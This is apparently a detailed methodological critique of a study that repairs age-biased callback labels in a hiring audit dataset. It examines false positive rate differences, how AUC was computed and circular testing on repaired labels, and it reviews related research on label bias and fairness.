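With 408 random swaps, the groups would also have equal callback rates, but FPRD would hardly change. FPRD would change sign only if the classifier had given callbacks to about 70 percent of the relabelled applicants, compared with 16 percent of applicants overall. Such a high share is possible, but it depends on how the repair chooses whom to relabel.

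### Published changes that exceed the limit

Sariola and colleagues report a change of 0.073, which is above even the generous limit of 0.055. The reported change is also too large in the data with the doubled gap. It is 0.171, but 860 swaps give a limit of 860/11,756 + 860/21,085 = 0.114, or about 0.10 with realistic false positive rates.

The same question applies to the network's headline result. The abstract describes cases in which EBR training appears to achieve parity on ordinary measures but leaves a disparity of about 10 percent. If parity means an FPRD near zero on recorded labels, relabelling would have to change the FPRD by about 0.095. But 408 swaps can change any classifier's FPRD by at most 0.055, so the network's FPRD on recorded labels should have been at least 0.040.

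Small errors in the counts cannot explain these excesses. The published group sizes add up to 38,933, not the printed total of 38,987, but 54 more applicants would hardly change the limit. Cross-validation doesn't matter much either, because each test part has about a fifth of the swaps and a fifth of the negatives, which leaves the ratios about the same. Some parts will have a wider callback gap and need more swaps, but this should roughly average out over the five runs.

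One possible cause is that the program changed more labels than necessary. A change of 0.073 would require at least 545 swaps, or about 635 with realistic false positive rates, even if the classifier predicted a callback for every relabelled applicant. For the doubled gap, the figures are about 1,310 and 1,540. A loop that stops only when the rates are exactly equal could overshoot in this way. However, an overshoot would leave older applicants with the higher callback rate, and Sariola and colleagues describe the repaired rates as equal.

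The two conditions may also have used different classifiers. The program may have deleted a new random set of applicants and fitted a new forest for each condition, in which case the decisions would differ. Ties could add to the difference. The forest's scores mostly move in steps of 0.02, so many applicants are likely to tie at the cut-off, and the order of the records may decide who gets a callback. But these chance differences should be small. Even if the two forests' callbacks were statistically independent, the standard error of the difference in FPRD would be about 0.006, while the published change exceeds the generous limit by 0.018. The chance differences would also have to shift the result in the same direction in both data sets.

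A third explanation is that the two conditions had different test applicants, for example because the program split or filtered the data differently. The published comparison would then mix the effect of the labels with the effect of the sample. Anyone with the researchers' public code should be able to check all three explanations by counting the changed labels and scoring one saved set of predictions against both versions of the test data. Until someone does this, the sizes of the reported changes are uncertain.

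### Test labels made by a similar model

The sign could still change within the limit, and the way the repair selects applicants makes this more likely. Algorithm 1 removes callbacks from the younger applicants with the largest estimated effects. An applicant can have a large effect only if the forest predicts a high chance of a callback for the younger version. A classifier trained on similar data will tend to give the same applicant a high score. The repair therefore tends to remove callbacks from the younger applicants whom the classifier is most likely to call back, so calling them back counts as a mistake.

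For older applicants, the result depends on how step 5's ambiguous wording is read, because the classifier is more likely to predict callbacks for those with the smallest effects than for those with the largest. If it predicted callbacks for an average share of the relabelled older applicants, the older group would not change the FPRD. The younger group could then add at most about 0.031, which would bring the forest's FPRD from −0.031 to about zero.

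*False Confidence* (Juni, Feragen and Parikh, 2026) shows how a close relationship between a model and its test labels can reverse the result of a fairness test. They trained a model to outline bones and discs in neck scans and tested it on 76 scans that experts had labelled. They scored the same predictions against labels from a second model, which had learned partly from the same expert-labelled scans. None of the 63 tests found a significant difference between groups with the expert labels, but 11 did with the model-made labels, all of them between age groups.

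On the model-made labels, the gap between the best and worst age groups fell from 2.7 to 0.6 points on a 100-point scale of overlap. But the two models shared many errors and agreed so closely that the variation within each group fell to about a quarter of its former level, which made the small gap statistically significant. Juni and colleagues recommend reporting the size of a disparity as well as its significance, and distrusting reference labels that match a model much more closely than expert labels do.

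The repair works differently in the age data, where it reverses labels instead of copying the model's predictions. Here too, though, the test labels are not independent of the classifier. If the repaired labels and the classifier share errors about which applicants appeal to employers, the labels can produce a disparity that reflects those errors.

### Callback shares as a check

Relabelling the test data cannot change the share of each group that the classifier selects for a callback. The demographic parity test, which Fawkes and colleagues found very robust, compares these shares. It suits an audit study because random assignment makes the groups' qualifications comparable.

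Sariola and colleagues do not report callback shares by age, but for the forest after EBR training, these can be roughly reconstructed from their other figures. The reconstruction assumes an overall false positive rate of 0.15 and a plausible split of the correct callbacks between the groups. The true positive rate in the table is the share of a group's positives that the classifier calls back. The repaired columns show the most extreme case, where the classifier called back all 816 relabelled applicants.

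| | Younger, recorded labels | Younger, repaired labels | Older, recorded labels | Older, repaired labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share with a callback from the classifier | 14.1% | 14.1% | 17.0% | 17.0% |
| False positive rate | 12.9% | 16.1% | 16.0% | 14.4% |
| True positive rate | 19.2% | 3.4% | 22.9% | 30.8% |

On the repaired labels, FPRD is positive, which Sariola and colleagues would read as discrimination against older applicants. Yet the classifier gives older applicants more callbacks overall, and among applicants with a positive label, older ones get callbacks far more often than younger ones. The relabelling turns younger applicants' correct callbacks into false positives and older applicants' false positives into correct callbacks, so it moves FPRD and the difference in true positive rates in opposite directions.

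The published 0.042 has the same implication without most of these assumptions. On repaired labels, 15.6 percent of each group is positive, so

gap in callback shares = 0.844 × FPRD + 0.156 × gap in true positive rates

If the classifier gave callbacks to equal shares of both groups, an FPRD of 0.042 would mean that its true positive rate was about 23 percentage points higher for older applicants. With an FPRD of 0.095, the network could have an equal or higher true positive rate for younger applicants only if its callback rate for them was at least eight percentage points higher than for older applicants. That gap would be well above the employers' 4.6 points, even though EBR had equalised callback rates in the network's training data.

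A classifier that gives each group the same share of callbacks could still be unfair, because it could choose the wrong people within each group. But the repaired labels are weak evidence of who the right people are, because even a large estimated effect of age rarely makes it likely that age determined a particular person's outcome.

The experiment on employers gives good reason to distrust the recorded labels, and therefore the apparent success of EBR training. The change of sign is strong evidence that FPRD is sensitive to the choice of labels, but little evidence that the forest still discriminates against older applicants. Based on the published figures, the EBR-trained forest probably gives older applicants callbacks slightly more often than younger ones.

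## What repaired training labels gain in fairness and lose in AUC

EBR training leaves the wrong labels in the training data, so Sariola and colleagues also repair the training labels, fit new classifiers to them, and test the classifiers on repaired test labels. This brings the forest closer to equal false positive rates than EBR training does, but its AUC falls slightly.

### Results on the original and doubled-gap data

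| Forest, tested on repaired labels | Original data | Doubled callback gap |
|---|---|---|
| FPRD after EBR training | 0.042 | 0.133 |
| FPRD after training on repaired labels | 0.017 | 0.049 |
| Reduction in FPRD | 60% | 63% |
| Reported fall in AUC | about 1 point | about 2.1 points |

On the original data, the reduction of 0.025 is about four times the standard error for two forests whose callbacks are independent, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. When the callback gap doubles, FPRD roughly triples under both kinds of training, so they are about equally sensitive to discrimination in proportional terms, although Sariola and colleagues suggest that the repair can be more robust because it starts from a lower level.

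The 60 percent reduction depends on the EBR-trained forest's FPRD of 0.042, which is higher than relabelling alone can explain. With that forest's decisions fixed, 408 swaps could have raised its FPRD to 0.024 at most, and more realistically to 0.016, about the same as the repaired forest's 0.017. The comparison is still valid if the program relabelled the same test applicants in the same way for both forests, but otherwise there may be no reduction.

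Sariola and colleagues plot the network's results after training on repaired labels but don't give the numbers. They describe the pattern as similar to the forest's. They also don't say which AUC the loss is measured from. It could be the 0.576 of the forest trained on unchanged data and tested on recorded labels, or the AUC of the EBR-trained forest tested on repaired labels. The 2025 version of the paper gives the loss as "roughly 1%", which would be only 0.006 if it meant one percent of 0.576, but the 2026 version specifies percentage points.

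### How large a one-point loss is

With an AUC of 0.576, the forest scores the applicant who got a callback above the one who did not in about 576 of 1,000 random pairs, compared with 500 for a coin flip. Losing one point of AUC (0.01) reduces its margin over chance from 76 pairs to 66, or by 13 percent. The network starts at 0.59, so the same loss would reduce its margin by 11 percent. A loss of 2.1 points would reduce the forest's margin by 28 percent if its AUC on the doubled-gap data also started at 0.576, but the paper does not report that starting value.

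Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, derived a standard error for AUC. For one test set in the age data, with about 1,218 callbacks and 6,568 rejections, their formula gives 0.009. The average over five test sets has a standard error of about 0.004. If the errors of two such averages are independent, their difference has a standard error of about 0.006, so a difference of one point (0.01) is less than two standard errors.

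Their sample-size formula leads to the same conclusion. If each classifier scored different people, researchers would need about 20,000 applicants with callbacks and 20,000 without for each classifier to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in AUC from 0.576 to 0.566, and the age data have 6,092 callbacks. Here both classifiers score the same applicants, so much of the chance variation cancels out, and Hanley and McNeil point out that such a paired comparison is much more powerful. Sariola and colleagues plot standard deviations that show how much each method varies between the five runs, but it would be more useful to know how much the difference between two methods varies.

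### Why accuracy is below 84 percent

Both classifiers are less accurate than a program that rejects everyone, but they have to call back 16 percent of applicants, while that program calls back no one. Because the number of callbacks is fixed, each wrong callback also takes an interview slot from someone with a positive label, so it produces two errors. Choosing the same number of applicants at random is a better baseline.

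If a classifier makes exactly as many callbacks as the employers did, its accuracy determines how many of those callbacks are correct.

| Method | Accuracy | Correct callbacks per 100 made | AUC of the yes-or-no decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject everyone | 84.4% | none made | 0.5 |
| Random callbacks | 73.6% | 15.6 | 0.5 |
| Forest | 77.6% | 28.5 | 0.576 |
| Network | 78.3% | 30.7 | 0.589 |

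The last column treats the classifier's output as a score of 1 for a callback and 0 for a rejection. All the applicants it calls back are then tied, as are all those it rejects. Since AUC counts a tied pair as half, it becomes

AUC = 0.5 + (true positive rate − false positive rate) / 2

The results for the forest and the network match the published AUCs of 0.576 and 0.59. This suggests that the researchers' program computed AUC from the yes-or-no decisions instead of the scores. The overall false positive rate would then be about 0.13 instead of the 0.15 assumed earlier, which hardly changes the limits on FPRD.

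A comparison with a much simpler method supports this suspicion. The callback rates that Neumark and colleagues published can be used to score each applicant by the average rate for their occupation, sex and age group (younger or older). If each occupation had equal numbers in the three original age bands, this method would have an AUC of 0.64 when computed from the scores and 0.565 when computed from yes-or-no decisions. The forest uses the same three features and many others, so it would be surprising if it ranked applicants much worse. The public code should show how the AUC was computed.

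If this reading is right, a one-point loss in AUC means that about 26.8 of every 100 applicants the forest calls back would have a positive label, instead of 28.5. The published AUC would also not measure how well the forest ranks applicants within the group it calls back or within the group it rejects.

Even a good model can have a low AUC, because callbacks may depend on things the résumé doesn't show. Suppose that half of all applicants have a 22 percent chance of a callback and the other half have a 10 percent chance. A model that ranked applicants by these exact chances would have an AUC of only 0.61. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) describes how to estimate the highest possible AUC. One version of the method averages several decisions about the same case, and its error shrinks as both the number of decisions per case and the number of cases grow. The age data have only one decision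 per application, so this version would not work no matter how many applicants there were.

### AUC can fall while the classifier stays the same

Six invented candidates show how the labels affect AUC. The second and third candidates swap labels, and all the scores stay the same.

| Score | Original label | Changed label |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
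| 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

There are nine pairs of one positive and one negative candidate. With the original labels, only the pair scoring 0.5 and 0.6 is in the wrong order, so AUC is 8/9, or 0.89. With the changed labels, the candidate scoring 0.7 is a negative who outranks two positives, so AUC is 7/9, or 0.78. The fall in AUC doesn't show whether the change corrected discrimination, in which case 0.78 is the classifier's true performance, or was a mistake, in which case 0.89 is.

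Each swap changes the number of correctly ordered pairs by the difference in rank between the two candidates. Here they are one rank apart, so one pair changes. In the age data, 408 swaps among 38,933 applicants therefore change AUC by

408 × 38,933 / (6,092 × 32,841) × difference in average percentile = 0.079 × difference in average percentile

The difference is the average position in the ranking of the older applicants who gain a callback minus the average position of the younger applicants who lose one, on a scale from 0 to 1. AUC falls by one point if these younger applicants rank about 13 percentile points higher on average than the older ones. When AUC is computed from yes-or-no decisions, it falls by one point if the classifier's callback rate is 25 percentage points higher for these younger applicants than for the older ones.

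Such differences are plausible, because a classifier trained on similar data tends to give high scores to the younger applicants whom the repair relabels. On the doubled-gap data, the repair makes about 860 swaps and fewer applicants have callbacks, so the multiplier rises from 0.079 to 0.213. A difference of ten percentile points would lower AUC by 2.1 points, so the larger loss on these data does not necessarily mean that the classifier got worse.

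### Separating the sources of the loss

The reported loss in AUC could come from a different model, from different test labels, or from repairs that made correct labels wrong. Only some of the paper's comparisons can distinguish these causes.

| Comparison | What differs | Source it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| EBR training, tested on recorded and on repaired labels | Test labels | Test labels, if the fitted classifier is the same |
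| EBR and repaired training, both tested on repaired labels | Training data | Model |
| Unchanged training with recorded test labels, and repaired training with repaired test labels | Both | None |

No comparison isolates the effect of wrong repairs, because that requires knowing which labels are correct. Two useful tests are also missing. The first would test the forest trained on unchanged data against repaired labels, which would show the effect of repairing the training labels without involving EBR. The second comparison also includes the effect of EBR's deletions, which remove about 5,000 of roughly 31,000 training records. The other missing test would compare the predictions of the forest trained on repaired labels with the recorded labels, to show how much worse it predicts what employers did.

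We should expect some loss in AUC on the recorded labels, because age predicts callbacks. Without age, the lookup table's AUC falls from 0.64 to 0.62 as a ranking and from 0.565 to 0.562 for yes-or-no decisions. A classifier that stops copying age discrimination should lose a similar amount, and that loss is harmless. But if the published AUCs come from yes-or-no decisions, it would account for only about a third of the reported one-point loss.

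*Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) studies how changes to training labels affect the prediction for one person. Given a data set, a learning algorithm and a maximum number of label changes, its method searches for a set of changes within that limit that reverses the retrained model's prediction for that person. The person's own data stay the same, so any difference in the prediction comes from the model. The method is meant to let people check whether biased training labels could have affected their own outcome, and it does not try to find the correct labels. For the age data, it could show which applicants' predicted callbacks depend on a few hundred doubtful labels.

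Wrong repairs add noise to the test labels as well as the training labels. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, give a formula for random errors when the scores stay the same:

AUC on altered labels = 0.5 + (1 − α − β) × (original AUC − 0.5)

Here α is the share of the altered positives that were originally negative, and β is the share of the altered negatives that were originally positive. For 408 random swaps, α is 6.7 percent and β is 1.2 percent. The forest's margin over chance therefore shrinks by 8 percent, and its AUC falls from 0.576 to 0.570. This calculation ignores any link between age and score. Random relabelling could cause more than half of the reported loss without correcting any discrimination. The formula also holds for AUC based on yes-or-no decisions.

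Menon and colleagues conclude that random errors do fairly little harm when choosing between models, because the model that ranks best on the altered labels also ranks best on the original ones. But Algorithm 1 selects labels by age and estimated effect, so its errors are not random in this sense. In *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan prove that, given enough data, a related result holds for a broad class of errors that depend on the individual case. Sariola and colleagues do not examine whether the repair's errors belong to that class.

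The number of wrong repairs also depends on what a fair employer would have done. Suppose discrimination took callbacks away from older applicants but gave younger ones no extra callbacks. The recorded data would then contain 1,186 wrong labels, all of them rejections of older applicants. Even with perfectly chosen swaps, each swap would correct one older applicant's label and make one younger applicant's label wrong. After 408 swaps, the callback rates would be equal, but there would still be 1,186 wrong labels.

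### Training and test labels from the same rule

Because Algorithm 1 produced both the training labels and the test labels, the comparison with the EBR-trained forest is circular and favours the forest trained on repaired labels. Keeping the test applicants out of the training data doesn't fix this. Suppose the estimates wrongly show a large effect of age for one type of younger applicant. Out of 1,000 such applicants in the training data, 200 got a callback and all 200 deserved it. The repair removes 100 of these callbacks, so the classifier learns that this type has a 10 percent chance and ranks it below other types with a 15 percent chance. The repair makes the same mistake in the test data, so the low ranking seems correct there. On unbiased labels, this type would have a 20 percent chance and rank above the others.

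Chance patterns can cause such a mistake, because the estimates for the test labels also come from the training data. If younger Spanish speakers happened to get unusually many callbacks in those data, the estimates for them would be too high in both the training and test sets. The repair would then remove too many of their callbacks from both.

A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for FPRD. The 408 younger applicants who lose their callbacks make up 3.6 percent of the younger group's negatives after the repair. Suppose the EBR-trained forest calls back 70 percent of them, and the forest trained on repaired labels calls back only 20 percent. If nothing else changed, FPRD would fall by 0.036 × 0.5 = 0.018, or almost three quarters of the reported reduction. The classifier would achieve this just by learning which kinds of younger applicants the repair relabels.

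Learning from the repaired labels is an improvement if the repair correctly identifies applicants who succeeded only because they were young, since the classifier should then stop calling them back. But the reported 60 percent fall in FPRD could also occur if the repair picks the wrong people and the classifier learns to reject applicants who deserved an interview.

Circularity should also raise AUC on repaired labels, since the classifier has learned part of the rule that produced them. AUC still fell, so other effects lowered it by more than circularity raised it, at least if the starting point was the EBR-trained forest tested on repaired labels. Because unbiased labels would not give the classifier this advantage, the loss on them might be larger than one point.

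Even with perfect labels, an FPRD of zero would not be the right goal. Isley and colleagues show that a model trained on unbiased labels can still treat otherwise identical applications differently by group, because the bias of a model trained on biased labels partly depends on the bias it would have had with unbiased labels. This is less of a concern in the age data, where résumé features were randomly assigned, but the remaining FPRD of 0.017 may not all come from uncorrected labels.

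### How to test the repair independently

Sariola and colleagues acknowledge that audit studies do not reveal applicants' true quality, so nobody can confirm that the corrected labels are fair. They also used few fairness measures and only one data set, which covers one protected attribute. They ask for simulation studies with different patterns of label bias and for further research on how discrimination, fairness and accuracy affect one another.

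Such a simulation could use real employers' decisions from the age data. The researchers could keep only the 13,401 younger applicants and randomly mark half of them as "older". Both halves would have about 1,250 callbacks and the same average quality. They would save the original labels, then reverse about 310 callbacks in the marked half to reproduce the original gap. They should reverse more callbacks in some jobs than in others, because a repair based on estimated effects has no differences to detect if discrimination is the same everywhere.

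The researchers could then train classifiers on the unrepaired biased labels and on the labels repaired by EBR, Algorithm 1, massaging, and random swaps. Testing every classifier on the saved labels would remove the circularity, because no repair would have altered them. The researchers could also count how many of the 310 reversed callbacks each method restored. Algorithm 1 would make about 155 swaps, so it could restore at most half of them, and it would remove about 155 genuine callbacks from the unmarked half. The experiment would thus also test the rule that keeps the total number of callbacks fixed.

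An easier check is to repair the labels with a deliberately meaningless rule, such as one that first takes callbacks away from younger applicants whose résumés use a particular Word template. If a forest trained on these labels also had a lower FPRD than the EBR-trained forest when both are evaluated on test labels changed by the same rule, the reduction reported for Algorithm 1 would be weak evidence that the algorithm finds discrimination.

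Human judgement could provide independent test labels. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) recommends a similar approach for labels made by language models. Researchers label a random sample by hand without seeing the outcome, measure the error of the machine-made labels in that sample, and subtract it from the estimate for the full data. For hiring, recruiters could judge a random sample of résumés with all signs of age removed, without seeing the recorded labels or the classifier's scores. Suppose FPRD is 0.017 on the full set of repaired labels, and in the sample it is 0.020 on the repaired labels and 0.050 on the recruiters' labels. The error is 0.020 − 0.050 = −0.030, so the corrected estimate would be 0.017 + 0.030 = 0.047.

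Detecting a difference as small as 0.025 would probably take several thousand judgements, and the recruiters might value different things from the employers in the experiment. Sariola plans to use existing bail decisions in which the bond amount changed after a request for review. These changes come from the courts, so they don't share the errors of a treatment-effect estimator, but they cover only cases in which someone asked for a review.

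## Studies in which less biased labels are known

Nobody can check the repaired labels in the age data, because nobody knows which applicants a fair employer would have called back. Researchers have got around this problem in two ways. Some start with labels they treat as correct, change a known share of them to imitate discrimination, train on the altered labels and test on the originals, as Sengamedu and Pham did for FairLabel. Others use data with two labels for each person, such as a student's predicted and actual results.

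Adding bias to labels artificially lets researchers vary its amount and count a method's mistakes. But they also choose its form, and a method that assumes the same form will tend to look good. Datasets with two sets of real labels, one less biased than the other, avoid this weakness, but they are rare, and even the less biased labels may be somewhat biased.

### When fairness and accuracy stop conflicting

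Most early experiments found that making a classifier fairer made it less accurate. Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019), in *Unlocking Fairness*, argued that this trade-off can come from testing on biased labels. If the test labels favour one group, a classifier that selects both groups at equal rates has to disagree with some of those labels.

In one study, the researchers' main assumption was that the unbiased label is independent of the protected attribute, so that the same share of each group merits a positive label. They used one data set that they generated and another, COMPAS, that contains records on criminal defendants in a Florida county. In COMPAS, they treated reoffending within two years as the unbiased label. Because the assumption does not hold in COMPAS, they also made a version of the test data by removing records until it did.

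They then added increasing amounts of label bias to the training data and compared an ordinary classifier with three fairness methods. The first penalises the model for giving the groups different average predictions. The second, reweighing, gives some training examples more weight so that group and label are no longer linked. The third applies the same penalty as the first, but to extra unlabelled data. They measured performance with F1, which combines the share of positive predictions that are right with the share of positive cases that the classifier finds.

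The fairer classifiers sometimes had lower F1 scores than the ordinary one on the biased labels, but they had higher scores on the unbiased labels, and their advantage grew with the amount of label bias. The assumption mattered, though, because in the COMPAS test data where the groups really differed, the fairness methods lowered F1 when there was little label bias and raised it only when there was a lot.

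Wick and colleagues concede that their argument may seem circular, since they assume that the truth is fair and then find that fairness helps. They answer that a classifier that guesses at random is also fair, so fairness alone does not guarantee accuracy. According to the review summary NeurIPS published for *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), the reviewers found the ideas more interesting than those in most papers but were dissatisfied with the experiments.

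The results differed for selection bias, in which the way people came to be in the data creates a link between group membership and other features. Wick and colleagues created this bias by making positive examples from the protected group rarer in the training data. The two methods that equalised the groups within the training data then overcompensated and became unfair to the other group. The method that used extra unlabelled data stayed close to equal selection rates, but only because those data had no selection bias.

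In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) explain both results mathematically. In their model of label bias, the chance that a label is wrong depends only on the person's group and true label. Wrong labels leave the features unchanged, so a given model has the same gap between the groups' average predictions on the biased data as on the fair data. If both groups merit equal rates of positive labels, closing that gap moves a model towards the fair one. Selection bias changes who is in the data, so even a fair model will usually have a gap on the biased data, and forcing it to zero overcorrects.

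In their own simulations, an adversarial method, which trains a model to keep a second model from inferring group membership, handled label bias best but selection bias badly. Reweighing worked less well than they expected even on selection bias, which it reverses in theory. They suspect that the weights have little effect on the random forest they used.

### If employers penalise every older applicant equally

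The formula that Favier and colleagues use for label bias also shows when individual effects are worth estimating. For people in one group with the same features,

recorded rate = (1 − d) × fair rate + u × (1 − fair rate)

Here *d* is the share of true positives that became negative, and *u* is the share of true negatives that became positive. Suppose that older applicants who merit a callback lose it 25 percent of the time, whatever their résumé, and that no other errors occur. This would reduce the younger group's callback rate of 18.7 percent to about 14.0 percent, the older group's actual rate. The table applies this 25 percent loss to two invented kinds of applicant.

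| | Strong résumés | Weak résumés |
|---|---|---|
| Callback rate when younger (fair rate) | 30% | 10% |
| Callback rate when older | 22.5% | 7.5% |
| Effect of being younger | 7.5 points | 2.5 points |
| Older rate after EBR deletions | 29.0% | 10.2% |

The effect is largest for the strongest applicants. If Algorithm 1 takes the largest effects first in both groups, it would sensibly start by giving callbacks to older applicants with strong résumés. But it would also take callbacks away from younger applicants with strong résumés, even though every younger applicant's label is correct.

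EBR training, by contrast, would come close to the fair rates without changing any labels. Deleting rejected older applicants at random multiplies every older applicant's odds of a callback by about 1.4. When callbacks are rare, this has nearly the same effect as undoing a 25 percent loss. So the wrong labels that EBR leaves in the data don't necessarily make the classifier unfair.

Favier and colleagues also point out that recovering the fair scores never changes the order of people within a group. It is equivalent to using a different cut-off for each group, which requires no individual estimates. Individual estimates can improve on group cut-offs only if discrimination varies with the features.

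In the age data, the effect of age on callbacks varies. Assuming the two older age bands were equally large, older women's callback rate for administrative jobs was about 62 percent of younger women's, while older men's rate for security jobs was about 89 percent of younger men's. A forest could therefore detect this variation, although choosing the number of swaps separately for each occupation would capture it too.

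If the estimates are poor, the repair could do harm. Favier and colleagues warn that changing the wrong people's labels can take the data further from the fair world. *Bias-Tolerant Fair Classification* (2021) reports that, under simulated label bias, two fairness methods achieved smaller gaps between groups than two methods designed for noisy labels, but had lower F1 scores. The paper attributes the lower scores to changing some people's predictions away from their true labels.

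### Two real labels for the same students

Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, tested fairness methods on data from 856 students, each labelled with both a person's prediction of how the student would do at school and how the student actually did. The protected attributes were sex and parents' education. The researchers trained ten methods on the human predictions, each at several strengths, and averaged the results over five random splits of the data.

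Fairer models were less accurate when tested on the human predictions, but the same models were more accurate when tested on the actual results. The methods with the best trade-off on the human predictions tended to do worse on the actual results. An analyst who chose a method for its small loss of accuracy on recorded labels could therefore pick one of the least accurate on the actual results.

This is stronger evidence than a simulation because nobody designed the bias. But it comes from one small data set, and Defrance and colleagues expect the actual results to still contain some bias. The labels also differ for reasons other than bias, since someone who knows little about a student can predict wrongly.

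One of the ten methods, label flipping, changes training labels directly. On a large census data set with only one set of labels, it had the same AUC as an untreated model, 0.812, when the researchers compared two groups. Keeping AUC high was easy in that comparison, partly because the untreated model's gap between the two groups was already small. When the researchers considered several protected attributes at once, label flipping met none of their three limits on the difference in selection rates.

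### More correct labels, but no better model

Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues (2023) compared six techniques, including the same label-flipping one, in *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness*. They used nine public data sets with between 312 and 15,111 records and chose a two-valued feature in each as the protected attribute. They then added one of two kinds of bias. "Positive bias" gave some members of one group a positive label regardless of their true label. "Balanced bias" did this and also gave some members of the other group a negative label.

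They trained logistic regression models on the original, biased and corrected labels. The table shows how the models trained on corrected labels did on the original test labels.

| Correction method | How it changes labels | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ordering-based (label flipping) | Flips the labels that a set of models most clearly outvotes | Hardly different from no correction |
| Polishing | Replaces each label with the majority prediction of several models | Slightly better balance of AUC and fairness |
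| Self-training | Trains on labels that pass a filter and relabels the most doubtful of the rest | Slightly better balance of AUC and fairness |
| Clustering-based | Gives people the label that is typical of similar people | Much fairer, but lower AUC |
| Bayesian entropy | Relabels people when several models confidently disagree with the label | Poor on both |
| Hybrid | Relabels doubtful cases when two very different models agree | Best at improving both |

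The ordering-based method recovered the largest share of original labels, but its models were hardly better than those trained on the biased labels. One reason may be that most labels are correct before any repair. If the only errors in the age data were 1,186 wrongly rejected older applicants, 97 percent of the recorded labels would be correct. A method that changed almost nothing would therefore recover a large share of the original labels but leave the discrimination in place.

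Oliveira e Silva and colleagues also tested each model on labels corrected by the same method as its training labels, as Sariola and colleagues do with their repair. Because they had the original labels, they could measure how misleading this was. AUC was higher on labels corrected by polishing, self-training and Bayesian entropy than on the original labels, and slightly lower on those corrected by the ordering-based method. With the hybrid method, it was about the same as on the original labels.

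The difference in false positive rates was more reliable. For all six methods it was close to the difference on the original labels, although the three methods that inflated AUC also slightly understated discrimination when there was a lot of bias. This gives some reason to trust the FPRD of the forest trained on repaired labels. But the six methods are general corrections for noisy labels, whereas Algorithm 1's swaps between groups change FPRD directly, so the forest's FPRD may be less trustworthy.

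### How label bias spreads through a model

Ceccon and colleagues measured how much harm uncorrected label errors do. They used five tabular datasets and two medical image datasets. In the training data, they changed a share of the disadvantaged group's positive labels to negative, and they left the test labels unchanged. They did not give the models the protected attribute. Their main measure was the true positive rate of the advantaged group minus that of the disadvantaged group, averaged over ten runs.

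| Data and disadvantaged group | No labels changed | 20% changed | 80% changed | All changed | AUC for guessing the group from other features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census incomes, women | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Chest X-rays, women | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
| German credit, aged 25 or under | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| US employment, people who are not white | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
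| COMPAS, African Americans | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Label bias did more damage than a shortage of data. When there was no label bias, removing the disadvantaged group from the training data usually changed the gap very little. When 20 percent of the group's positive labels were wrong, six of eight comparisons showed a smaller gap with the group left out than with it included, though most of these differences were within the margin of error.

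The last column helps explain why the gap grew much more in some data sets than in others. A model can learn to penalise only the group if the other features reveal who belongs to it; otherwise the penalty spreads to everyone. In COMPAS, changing all the positive labels of African Americans lowered the true positive rate from 68 to 7 percent for African Americans and from 85 to 22 percent for white defendants. Another type of model no longer gave anyone a positive prediction, so both rates fell to zero and the gap disappeared.

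These results suggest comparing label repair on the age data with training a classifier without age group and résumé type. Neumark and colleagues assigned skills at random, so the rest of the résumé reveals little about age, and such a classifier would have almost no way to penalise older applicants in particular. If employers penalised all older applicants equally, label bias would lower everyone's predicted chances but barely change the ranking. Sariola and colleagues keep age group among the features, so their results don't show whether label repair does better than leaving it out.

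### Admissions scores with an added male advantage

In ordinary applications, leaving out the protected attribute is much less effective, as Isley and colleagues found when they altered the scores of master's applicants in favour of men. They raised men's scores and lowered women's by an average of 0 to 2.5 points on a scale from 4 to 20, and also used this experiment to compare remedies.

Their basic model used text embeddings, long lists of numbers that a language model produces to represent a document. They trained it on the altered scores and admitted the 20 percent of applicants with the highest predictions. As the male advantage rose to 2.5 points, women's share of the admitted class fell almost to zero. The class's average original score also fell, because less qualified men took the places of more qualified women.

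| Remedy | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalisation | Removes the parts of the embedding that correlate with gender | Moderate bias remained, and the class was weaker than with the rubric |
| Redaction | Makes names, pronouns and other signs of gender neutral | A model could still guess gender with an AUC of 0.81, down from 0.996 |
| Prediction averaging | Averages the predictions for a male and a female version of each application | Better than most alternatives, but with fewer women and a weaker class than with the rubric |
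| Rubric | Replaces the embedding with 396 measures chosen with admissions staff | Almost no bias, and the most balanced and highest-scoring class |

A language model scored every application on the rubric measures, which include grades in particular courses, work history and the strength of recommendation letters. These scores predicted gender much less accurately than the embeddings did, with an AUC of 0.62.

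Models that used embeddings, with or without the rubric, predicted the biased scores more accurately than a model that used only the rubric, but they predicted the original scores less accurately. Isley and colleagues explain this with a 2024 result by Michael Zanger-Tishler, Julian Nyarko and Goel that adding features can make predictions of the true label worse when the training labels are biased.

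The algebra is short. Let *d* be the amount by which the extra features change a prediction, and *e* the original score minus the prediction without them. With unlimited data, adding the features changes the mean squared error as follows:

fall in error on the biased score = average of d²

rise in error on the original score = average of d² − 2 × average of (d × e)

If the extra features are unrelated to the original score once the rubric is known, the last term is zero, and the model loses exactly as much accuracy on the original score as it gains on the biased one. Age is a similar feature in the audit data, since it helps a classifier predict callbacks but carries almost no information about qualifications.

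However, the test favoured the rubric, because the researchers based the rubric on the officers' own scoring guide and then treated the officers' scores as the truth. They therefore repeated the analysis with first-year grades in quantitative courses for students who had enrolled. The rubric models again chose better students than the embedding models. When the researchers instead judged the admitted classes by earlier grades and entrance test scores, the rubric was competitive but not always the best.

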